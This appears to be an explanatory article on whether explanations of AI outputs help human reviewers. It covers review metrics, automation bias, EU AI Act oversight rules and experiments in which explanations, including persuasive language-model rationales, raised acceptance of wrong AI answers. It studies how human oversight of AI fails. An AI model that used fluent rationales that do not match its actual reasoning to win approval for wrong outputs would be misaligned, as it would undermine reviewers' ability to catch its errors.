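# Explanations of AI decisions for human reviewers, and whether they make review efficient

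## What explanations for reviewers are and how review is measured

Banks, public agencies, hospitals and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose outputs often take effect only after a person approves them. For example, an analyst blocks or releases a payment that a model has scored as probable fraud, or an employee sends or rewrites a letter that a language model has drafted. The person who accepts, corrects or rejects the output is the reviewer. Many systems also give the reviewer an explanation, which is an account of why the system produced the output or why the output is right.

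Many of the techniques for making such explanations come from explainable AI, a research field that grew quickly in the 2010s because the best-performing models had become too complicated for anyone to read directly. Engineers wanted the techniques for debugging. Designers of review software hoped that reviewers who could see the reasons for an output would decide faster and still notice when it was wrong. But a plausible explanation can also make a wrong output easier to accept.

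Reviewing single outputs is one part of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They list three forms of success, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails. In error detection, a person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone, which other researchers call complementary performance. Most review work is error detection, which, according to Gaube and colleagues, depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the reviewer is and whether the available interventions work. An explanation can help with the first two, but it can't help a reviewer who sees the error and has no authority to stop it.

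### One flagged transfer, explained eight ways

In an invented case, someone uses a customer's account at 03:12 to send €1,840 to a payee the customer has never paid. The transfer comes from a phone new to the bank and has the reference "urgent customs fee parcel". The bank's model holds the transfer and puts it in an analyst's queue. In the simplest design, the screen shows only the verdict "probable fraud" and a score of 0.91. The analyst also has the account history and a telephone, but there are many other cases in the queue.

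A feature attribution splits that score among the input factors. The screen might start from the model's average score of 0.02 and show +0.31 for the amount, +0.27 for the unknown phone, +0.22 for the new payee, +0.12 for the hour and −0.03 for the age of the account, for a total of 0.91. One common method, Shapley values, comes from game theory. Software calculates how much the prediction changes when a factor is added to those already included, then averages that change over every order in which the factors could be added. Twenty factors have about 2.4 billion billion orders, so programs usually approximate the average.

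Word highlighting applies the same idea to text. The software deletes a word from the reference line, runs the model again and measures how far the score falls. Here "urgent" and "customs fee" would probably be highlighted.

The screen could instead show a similar past case. Software turns every transfer into a list of numbers, measures the distance between lists and fetches the nearest transfer whose outcome the bank knows, such as one of €1,790 in March that the customer later reported as a scam. The screen could also show a counterfactual, such as that the transfer would have passed if the amount had been under €600. Software finds a counterfactual by searching through changes to the inputs until it reaches a small change that reverses the verdict.

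Language models have brought other kinds of explanation into use. A retrieved passage is text that a search program finds by comparing the case with a store of documents, such as the paragraph of the bank's manual that tells staff to hold first-time transfers mentioning customs charges. A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, such as "This transfer resembles a parcel scam, because the customer has no history with the payee and the reference suggests pressure." A language model generates the rationale word by word, as it generates any other text, and this process does not guarantee that the rationale matches the computation behind the verdict.

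Suppose the bank uses a software agent, meaning a language model that can act through other programs. The system running the agent can log each step, and this log is called a trace. It might show that the agent searched the fraud register and found no entry, opened the payee's record and found that the account was nine days old, rang the customer twice without an answer, and then proposed a hold. Finally, a critique is a list of suspected faults in the output, produced on instruction by a second model or a second run of the same one. In this case, the critique might be that nobody checked whether the customer had recently ordered goods from abroad, which would make a customs fee ordinary.

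People easily confuse two aims of these explanations, which are to report what caused the output and to help someone check whether the output is right. Faithfulness is the researchers' term for how accurately an explanation reports the cause, and testing it takes experiments on the model itself. The passage from the manual can help the analyst check the score even if it had no influence on the score. Even a perfectly faithful attribution can fail to help, because knowing that the amount added 0.31 does not settle whether the customer meant to send the money. Causes do sometimes expose errors. If most of the score came from the customer's postcode, an experienced analyst would have good reason to distrust it. But the analyst has to know which causes are bad, and for many models and cases nobody knows this with much confidence.

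Without an explanation, the analyst may have to check the payee's record, search through recent orders and make a phone call to establish whether the transfer is fraudulent. The time and effort this takes is the verification cost. An explanation saves work only if it replaces or shortens one of those steps. The passage from the manual does so by shortening a search. The attribution doesn't shorten any of the steps, although it may help the analyst decide where to look first.

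### Speed, catches and misses

Four quantities describe a review process:

- *t*, the average number of seconds a reviewer spends on a case
- *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects
- *f*, the false rejection rate, which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects

In an hour a reviewer gets through 3600/*t* cases. A share *e* of these are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. So:

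errors caught per hour = 3600 · *e* · *d* / *t*

errors let through per 1,000 outputs = 1000 · *e* · (1 − *d*)

Claims about efficient review can mislead because only the first formula includes time. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong and that reviewers without explanations take 60 seconds per output and catch 80% of the errors. After the bank adds explanations, they take 40 seconds and catch 60%. Catches per hour rise from 2.4 to 2.7, but errors let through double from 10 to 20 per 1,000 outputs. The table compares this outcome with two better ones, and all the numbers are invented.

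| Review process | Seconds per case | Error detection rate | Errors caught per hour | Errors let through per 1,000 | Reviewer hours per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 80% | 2.4 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Faster, less careful | 40 | 60% | 2.7 | 20 | 11.1 |
| Slower, more careful | 60 | 90% | 2.7 | 5 | 16.7 |
| Faster, equally careful | 40 | 80% | 3.6 | 10 | 11.1 |

Two of the rows have the same 2.7 catches per hour, but four times as many errors get through in one as in the other. A company that reported only catches per hour would miss this difference. Most buyers of such software presumably want the result in the last row.

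Which formula to use depends on what happens to outputs that nobody reviews. If every output must be reviewed, the right measure is errors let through per 1,000 outputs, and the faster process saves time but misses more errors. But suppose that 1,000 outputs arrive each day, 50 of them wrong, and that the bank pays for eight hours of review and releases the rest unchecked. The 60-second process then covers 480 outputs and catches about 19 errors, while the 40-second process covers 720 and catches about 22. When there are too many outputs to review, faster and less careful review can therefore prevent slightly more harm than careful review of about half of them.

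*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) is a theoretical paper on review overload in institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit material and generative AI makes submitting easy. Naito's condition for real review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and the detection rate falls either way. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners searched less after promotions that cut their hours per application, and that they granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

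An explanation that makes review faster lowers L, which delays overload in Naito's model. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays flat, permanently cutting L by a third (from 60 seconds to 40) delays overload by ln(1.5)/ln(1.3) years, or about a year and a half, assuming the faster review is as thorough as the old one. Naito describes the model as uncalibrated, so the figure illustrates how a one-off gain in speed compares with steady growth and is not a prediction for any real office.

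The same paper points out that an institution sees the errors its reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, at least until a customer complains or something breaks. This applies well beyond overloaded offices. In the invented bank, management would see shorter handling times and more catches per hour, but its dashboard would not show that missed fraud had doubled. To measure *d*, someone has to know the right answer for a sample of cases independently of the reviewer, for example by planting known errors or paying for a thorough second check.

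False rejections also need to be counted. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who sees 1,000 outputs and catches 40 of the 50 errors would, with a false rejection rate of even 10%, also block legitimate payments for 95 customers. Fewer than a third of the reviewer's rejections would be correct. Overall accuracy, which many experiments use as their main result, is misleading here because this reviewer is right in 89.5% of cases, less often than someone who approves everything without looking, who is right in 95%.

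### Automation bias, sensitivity and criterion

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to go along with it, a tendency called automation bias. Psychologists were studying it in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. They distinguished errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, which here means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Explanations could in principle reduce over-reliance by giving reviewers a reason to doubt the output. They could also increase it, since a fluent paragraph beside the verdict looks like evidence of competence. Naito cites research that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and other work in which explanations often failed to reduce automation bias.

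A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias. A reviewer who accepts 97% of outputs may be asleep, or may be working with a system that is right 97% of the time. The detection rate alone does not settle the matter either, because a reviewer can raise it by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s, deals with this by splitting performance in two. Each output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, on average more for wrong outputs than for right ones, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages: how well the reviewer tells right from wrong. Criterion is the position of the threshold: how readily the reviewer rejects anything. (Medical researchers often use "sensitivity" for what is here the error detection rate, which causes some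 confusion.)

Both follow from *d* and *f*. If z(*p*) converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then, under the usual assumption that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width:

sensitivity = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

criterion = −½ · [z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

The invented reviewer from earlier, who catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, has a sensitivity of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. After the bank adds explanations, the reviewer catches only 60% of wrong outputs. If false rejections also fall to 3%, sensitivity is still about 2.1, but the criterion rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones as well as before, but has become more lenient. If false rejections stay at 10%, sensitivity falls to about 1.5, and the explanations have made the reviewer worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

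Leniency can be the right policy. In the first variant, the bank misses 10 more frauds per 1,000 transfers and blocks about 66 fewer legitimate payments. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs. But a bank that wants more lenient analysts can tell them to be more lenient, without giving them explanations. Explanations aid review only if they increase analysts' sensitivity or let them reach the same sensitivity in less time, and researchers can't show either by publishing only how often people agreed with the AI.

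### Planted errors and real error rates

Researchers who test explanations often use a much larger share of wrong outputs than real work contains, mostly because few research budgets can cover the number of reviews a realistic share would require. Estimating a detection rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points either way takes roughly 80 wrong outputs. That means 1,600 reviews if 5% of outputs are wrong, and 160 if 50% are.

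The share of wrong outputs in an experiment also affects whether an explanation appears useful. Suppose an explanation raises the detection rate by five percentage points and the false rejection rate by two. If half the outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 25 more errors per 1,000 outputs and reject 10 more correct ones, which looks like a clear gain. If 5% are wrong, as they might be in real use, reviewers catch only 2.5 more errors and reject 19 more correct outputs, and many managers would turn the explanation off.

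Readers can correct for this part by taking *d* and *f* from the experiment and using the error share of their own work. The correction fails if the rates themselves change with the error share, as they probably do. Naito, summarizing earlier research, notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. A participant who sees a wrong answer every other minute stays alert and learns what wrong answers look like, while an analyst who sees one in twenty, or one in five hundred, has a strong incentive to skim. Detection rates from experiments with many planted errors are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary work. The effect on the measured benefit of explanations is harder to guess. The benefit could shrink when errors are rare, because inattentive people do not read explanations, or grow, because a good explanation might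 draw attention to the rare case that needs it.

### What the law demands

European law requires both human review and explanations for some AI systems. Most of the EU AI Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the Act's rule on human oversight, which requires companies that supply these systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on outputs automatically, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration,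 border control and asylum.

Article 14 refers to explanations only indirectly, by mentioning "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account. It does not require suppliers to attach an explanation to each output. It also sets no minimum detection rate or time per case, so a review process that misses most errors could in principle satisfy much of its wording. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act concentrates on suppliers and does too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must handle per hour.

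These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

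The flagged transfer would probably fall outside these rules. An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, explains that a financial system whose main purpose is fraud detection does not count as high-risk. However, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists a very similar system as high-risk, in which software flags benefit applications for possible fraud and a case handler then takes over. The page also exempts some systems, including one that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption therefore depends on the handler opening the reports, which people tend to do less when the summary is good.

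The act separately gives a right to explanation to people whom a decision seriously affects. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right covers all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The postponement did not change this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, so the right probably applies to few decisions until then.

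An older right, in the EU's data protection regulation, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked for this information, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company making the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to give a counterfactual, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result.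 If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

These rules can still apply to a decision that a human signs. According to another article on Mondaq, the same court held in the earlier SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender or phone company "draws strongly" on it.

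An explanation that satisfies the Austrian customer would not necessarily help a reviewer. The customer reads it after the decision, has days to consider it and a personal interest in contesting the decision, and already knows whether the underlying facts are true. Faithfulness matters a great deal to the customer, because challenging a reason the company never used wastes an appeal. The reviewer reads the explanation before the decision takes effect, perhaps for 40 seconds, and usually does not know the facts. "You would have passed with €300 more monthly income" gives the customer something to act on, but a copy of the payslip would be more useful to the reviewer, who needs to check whether the income figure in the file is correct.

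## Product reviews, exam questions and mazes: laboratory tests of when explanations help

By 2021 many experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI system explains its recommendations, but the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so participants could have improved that much just by accepting its recommendations more often, and using the AI without the participants would have been more accurate.

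Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) made this criticism in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They tested whether explanations produce complementary performance, which is possible only if the person and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If they fail on the same questions, working together gains nothing, but if their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right on about 97% of the questions. A good explanation would help the person get closer to 97% by making it easier to tell which answer to believe when the two disagree.

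### Equal accuracy, with and without reasons

Bansal and colleagues picked material on which people and the AI were about equally good. In two tasks, participants judged whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive or mostly negative. People working alone in pilot studies got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right, so the researchers selected 50 reviews of each kind on which their model got 84% right. The third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the logic-heavy entrance exam for American law schools. People scored 67% and the model 65%.

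The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, and about 100 people completed each version of each task. Participants earned money for every right answer. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI's advice was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn the bonus by always accepting it.

Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The rest saw the answer, the score and an explanation, which for the reviews came in four versions:

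- highlights on the words that counted most towards the AI's answer
- highlights for the AI's answer and, in another colour, for the opposite answer
- an adaptive version, which showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%
- the same adaptive version with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand

The researchers included the hand-picked phrases to test whether better explanations would help more. They found no software that could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of them prepared short arguments for both right and wrong options.

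On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, while those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, above the AI's own 84%. People with this help also outscored both the AI and people working alone on the book reviews and the LSAT questions. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score alone in any task, even when a researcher had written them. On the beer reviews, people who saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%.

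Two opposite effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. When the AI was right, people who saw the reasons for its answer were more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. When it was wrong, they were less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. The explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether or not the answers were right, but did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

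The book reviews were an exception. People who saw highlights there did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because the AI erred mostly on reviews that people found easy. Participants noticed its mistakes early and may have learned to distrust it. The effect of explanations therefore seems to depend on how obvious the AI's errors are, which a company can't easily know before it deploys a system.

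The experiment measured accuracy but not speed. Afterwards, among participants who said they had used the highlights, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said they had used them to get through the text faster. Only 17% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, and for the LSAT arguments only 2% did. If these reports are accurate, highlights may have saved some reading time without lowering average accuracy, but in the beer task participants caught fewer of the AI's errors when they had highlights.

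### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the LSAT data. Its results suggest that if explanations make people accept too much AI advice, telling them to accept less would help very little.

Their method looks at questions on which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and compares the participants with two other choosers. The ideal chooser always takes whichever answer is more likely to be right. The restricted chooser must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the participants did, but does so on the best questions. The gap between the ideal and restricted choosers is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted chooser and the participants is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting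 it on the wrong questions.

In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each is right on 50. An ideal chooser accepts the AI's answer on the 50 questions where it is right and gets all 100 right. A participant accepts it 60 times, on 35 questions where the AI is right and 25 where it is wrong, and gets 60 right. An ideal chooser who had to accept 60 times would get 90 right. So 10 of the participant's 40 missed questions come from accepting too often, and 30 come from misjudging which answers to accept.

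Guo and colleagues found that Bansal's participants accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal chooser would have. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the shortfall was discrimination loss. None of the explanations significantly reduced either loss.

The split is approximate because the method assumes that people form their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Bansal's participants saw the AI's answer from the start. The main calculation also sets a very high standard, since its ideal chooser in effect knows which answer was right, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious version. If they are correct, a general warning to trust the AI less would do little good, and reviewers instead need a way to tell its bad answers from its good ones.

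### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice, whereas some psychologists treat it as a built-in bias. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to lose by not checking. On this view, checking the explanation in most earlier experiments took about as much effort as doing the task, so participants had little reason to use it.

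Vasconcelos and colleagues put their account in words, but it can also be written as an inequality. A reviewer checks an output when

*c* < *p* · *q* · *L*

Here *c* is the time and effort the reviewer spends on checking, *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error and lead to the right answer, and *L* is what the reviewer loses by letting a wrong output through.

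An explanation can lower *c* by shortening the check, or raise *q* by making errors easier to see. It can also lower *p*, because people check less when reasons make an answer look more credible. An explanation that lowered *p* without changing *c* or *q* would produce roughly what Bansal and colleagues saw, though neither team tested this directly.

To test the account, the researchers used mazes, whose difficulty they could adjust. Each maze was small (10 × 10), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50) and had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Participants who got an explanation saw a highlighted line from the start to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The researchers recruited American participants on Prolific,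 a website for paid research volunteers. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted line made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It made no reliable difference in medium mazes either, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In large mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only the named exit, and were more accurate overall.

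The second study gave participants the same information in a form that was harder to use. Instead of seeing the route as a line, they read it in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, in both medium and large mazes, and did no better than people who had no explanation. This matters for the design of review software, because a complete and correct account of the AI's route did not help when it was tedious to check.

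A small third study did the opposite and turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But each of them saw only about three, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent.

The fourth study paid its 114 participants either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents. By the inequality, if a participant expects one answer in five to be wrong, checking is worth at most 10 cents per maze at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower. The other studies paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 10 cents pays for half a minute of checking and 0.2 cents pays for less than a second.

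Finally, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving mazes without an explanation for 100 credits and solving them with one for fewer credits. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) for the highlighted line than for the written directions. They also gave up more credits for the line in medium mazes than in small ones.

The five studies had 731 participants in total. Some people's results count in more than one study, because the second and third studies reused groups from the first. A fluke among the people who saw highlighted lines in the first study would distort all three. But the fourth study used new participants, and the highlighted line again reduced over-reliance in large mazes.

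The inequality implies that checking at the invented bank has only a quarter of the benefit if 5% of the model's verdicts are wrong rather than 20%, so explanations have to be much quicker to check before analysts will bother. This fits the evidence Naito cites that people check less when errors are rare. *L* is the analyst's own loss, not the bank's. An analyst who releases a fraudulent transfer of €1,840 does not have to repay it, so skimming can make sense for the analyst even when the bank would much prefer a proper check.

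The account is also rather flexible. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal's experiment because the reviews were too easy to need them and the LSAT arguments were too complicated. Both suggestions may be right, but the account could explain almost any disappointing result this way unless someone measures the effort of checking in advance. The study with credits is a step towards doing that. The maze studies were designed to measure over-reliance, not decision time, so they don't show directly that anyone worked faster.

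### Answers that come with a certificate

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their view, it doesn't much matter whether the explanation is easy to understand or faithfully reports how the AI reached the answer. Weld had also worked on the Bansal experiment.

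They compare a good explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. One example comes from the problem of deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every large network. But anyone can check a finished colouring, which is the certificate, by looking at each line once. Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check in this way include a class called NP-complete.

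A highlighted path in a maze serves the same purpose. A person can check the route by following it, instead of trying many dead ends to find the way out. The comparison is loose because a computer can solve a maze quickly, but a human reviewer still gets the same advantage.

Whether an explanation can serve as a certificate depends on the question as well as the format. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it decides that a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader can't confirm the answer from that sentence, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. In a maze, a path to one exit shows that a person can reach that exit, but not that it is the nearest one. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to show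 the shortest path to every exit to prove that.

Even in the original task, checking a path can prove only that an exit is reachable, which it does when the path is unbroken. If the path goes through a wall, another route to the exit might still exist. Participants in the maze experiments could ignore this difficulty because a broken path always accompanied a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues note that an explanation computed from a case and the AI's answer adds no information for a perfectly rational person who already has both. Its value for real people has to come from saving them effort or directing their attention.

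Fok and Weld doubt that reviewers often notice when an AI's reasons are bad, as many designers hope they will. An AI is frequently wrong for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. It can also be right for reasons that look foolish, and a reviewer who objects to those reasons then rejects a correct answer. Even a reviewer who correctly rejects an answer may still have to solve the problem from scratch. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI is right on only 10% of questions, but reviewers can check its answers perfectly. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82% with its help, and someone who is right 50% of the time reaches 55%.

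As evidence, Fok and Weld compiled a 29-row table of published experiments, in which each row pairs a study with a task. They classified each explanation by whether it enabled verification, and each result by whether it showed complementary performance.

| | Clear complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
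| Explanation allows checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes are the maze studies, a trivia game, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Two of the three entries in the middle column are from Bansal's experiment. The failures include predictions of income, house prices and reoffending, most of them explained with feature attributions.

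The perfect match is a reason for caution. Fok and Weld classified explanations in studies whose results were already public, so it means very little that the chance of picking exactly the five successes from the 29 rows at random is 1 in 118,755. Some of the classifications could have gone the other way. Two of the rows concern multiple-choice questions about long texts with written rationales. Fok and Weld decided that the interactive rationales allowed checking and the static ones did not, and only the interactive ones led to complementary performance. That classification may well be correct, since people can ask follow-up questions only with the interactive rationales, but knowing the results could have influenced it.

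The results column also involves some judgment. Bansal and colleagues listed a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, apparently the same one, among the studies without complementary performance, and noted that it gave no exact accuracy for the AI. In a fairer test, people who had not seen the results would rate how checkable each explanation was, and researchers would compare those ratings with the outcomes. Until then, the table illustrates the argument more than it confirms it. Vasconcelos's comparison of highlighted and written routes is probably better evidence, because the researchers changed the effort of checking and kept almost everything else constant.

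### Questions with no checkable answer

Fok and Weld accept that if verification is all that matters, as they argue, no explanation will help much when nobody can check the answer at the time. Many decisions that people make with AI advice are like this. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay, for example, depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

These cases also cause trouble for the usual definition of over-reliance. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, the AI recommends approving both, and only one borrower repays. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the advice relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nothing distinguished the applications. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely than the officer to be right, given what was known at the time. A bank still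 needs to count the bad loans its reviewers approve, but the count alone does not show that the reviewers were careless.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the claim that useful explanations must allow verification, arguing that it leaves out the ways in which explanations, predictions and the facts of a case can be correlated. An explanation can change how likely a prediction is to be correct without proving whether it is. Suppose the bank finds that its fraud verdicts are wrong 40% of the time when the customer's postcode contributed most of the score, and 5% of the time otherwise. An analyst who knows this should check the postcode cases first, even though the attribution proves nothing about any single transfer.

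This objection seems right in principle, but somebody has to collect those error rates and give them to the analysts, and the experiments so far have mostly shown people the reasons without the error rates. A reviewer can use a certificate, by contrast, without a statistical record of the system's past mistakes.

Language models have made the issue more pressing because they can write a fluent rationale for any answer, whether or not readers can check it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such rationales with 320 people recruited on Prolific. Half predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a secondary school student had passed a course. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, made predictions that were right about 70% of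 the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read a rationale, which the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The rationales made no detectable difference to people's accuracy. People who read neutral rationales accepted the AI's predictions significantly more often than people who saw the predictions alone. Rationales written to be extremely persuasive had less effect on acceptance, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra acceptance was of wrong predictions.

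Marusich and colleagues also measured response times, and people who read the extremely persuasive rationales were the slowest to answer. The rationales appeared word by word, and the timer started only after the last word, so people took longer in total than the recorded times, which exclude any reading they did while the text was appearing. Fok and Weld would expect these results, because nothing on the screen could have told participants whether a particular student had really passed.

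Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a task closer to everyday life. They had 240 people from Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. The participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each judged 16 cars from photographs and technical specifications, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

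Half the participants also saw written explanations. Averaged over the other conditions, participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but this difference was not reliable. If overriding counts as rejection, the false rejection rate fell from 30.1% to 25.4%, while the error detection rate stayed about the same. The calculated sensitivity is about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, compared with 2.1 for the invented bank reviewer in the earlier example. Participants could barely tell good advice from bad, and the experiment gives no firm evidence that explanations changed that.

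Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, which was only just significant. But accuracy in the four groups ranged from 62% to 67%, and accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. When participants overrode the advice, they rejected correct advice more than twice as often as they corrected wrong advice. They improved mainly by overriding the advice less often. Bansal and colleagues had found the same weakness in the experiments before 2021.

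Mishra and colleagues also showed half the participants what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, next to its overall verdict. This raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The change came from cars on which the two partial verdicts agreed. When they conflicted, showing them did not change people's decisions. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Outside the laboratory, agreement might be a sign of accuracy, so the habit may be less harmful there.

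The researchers had limited the photograph explanations to the car's visible condition and the specification explanations to its technical data. Participants could read the model's explanation of why a price was fair, but they did not get a list of recent sale prices for similar cars to check the price against.

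## Fraud analysts and clinicians shown the factors behind a prediction

Most participants in those experiments were amateurs who had little information beyond what was on the screen. Fraud analysts and clinicians know what an ordinary case looks like, and they can usually check the AI's prediction against the customer's history or the patient's test results, so they should be better at noticing when an AI has used a bad reason. Researchers have mostly tested them with feature attributions and, for medical images, with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the prediction.

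### Dividing a score among its factors

Factors are difficult to score separately because they interact. A new phone may raise a fraud score slightly on its own but a lot when the payee is also new, so its effect depends on which other factors the software has already taken into account.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide a team's winnings among members who achieve more together than separately. A widely used program called SHAP applies his solution to predictions. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average score when the factors in a set *S* have the values of the case in question and all other factors vary as they usually do. With *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is:

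φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out factor *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of factors in the set, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 (0! is defined as 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The formula gives the average change in the score, across all orders, when *i* joins the factors ahead of it.

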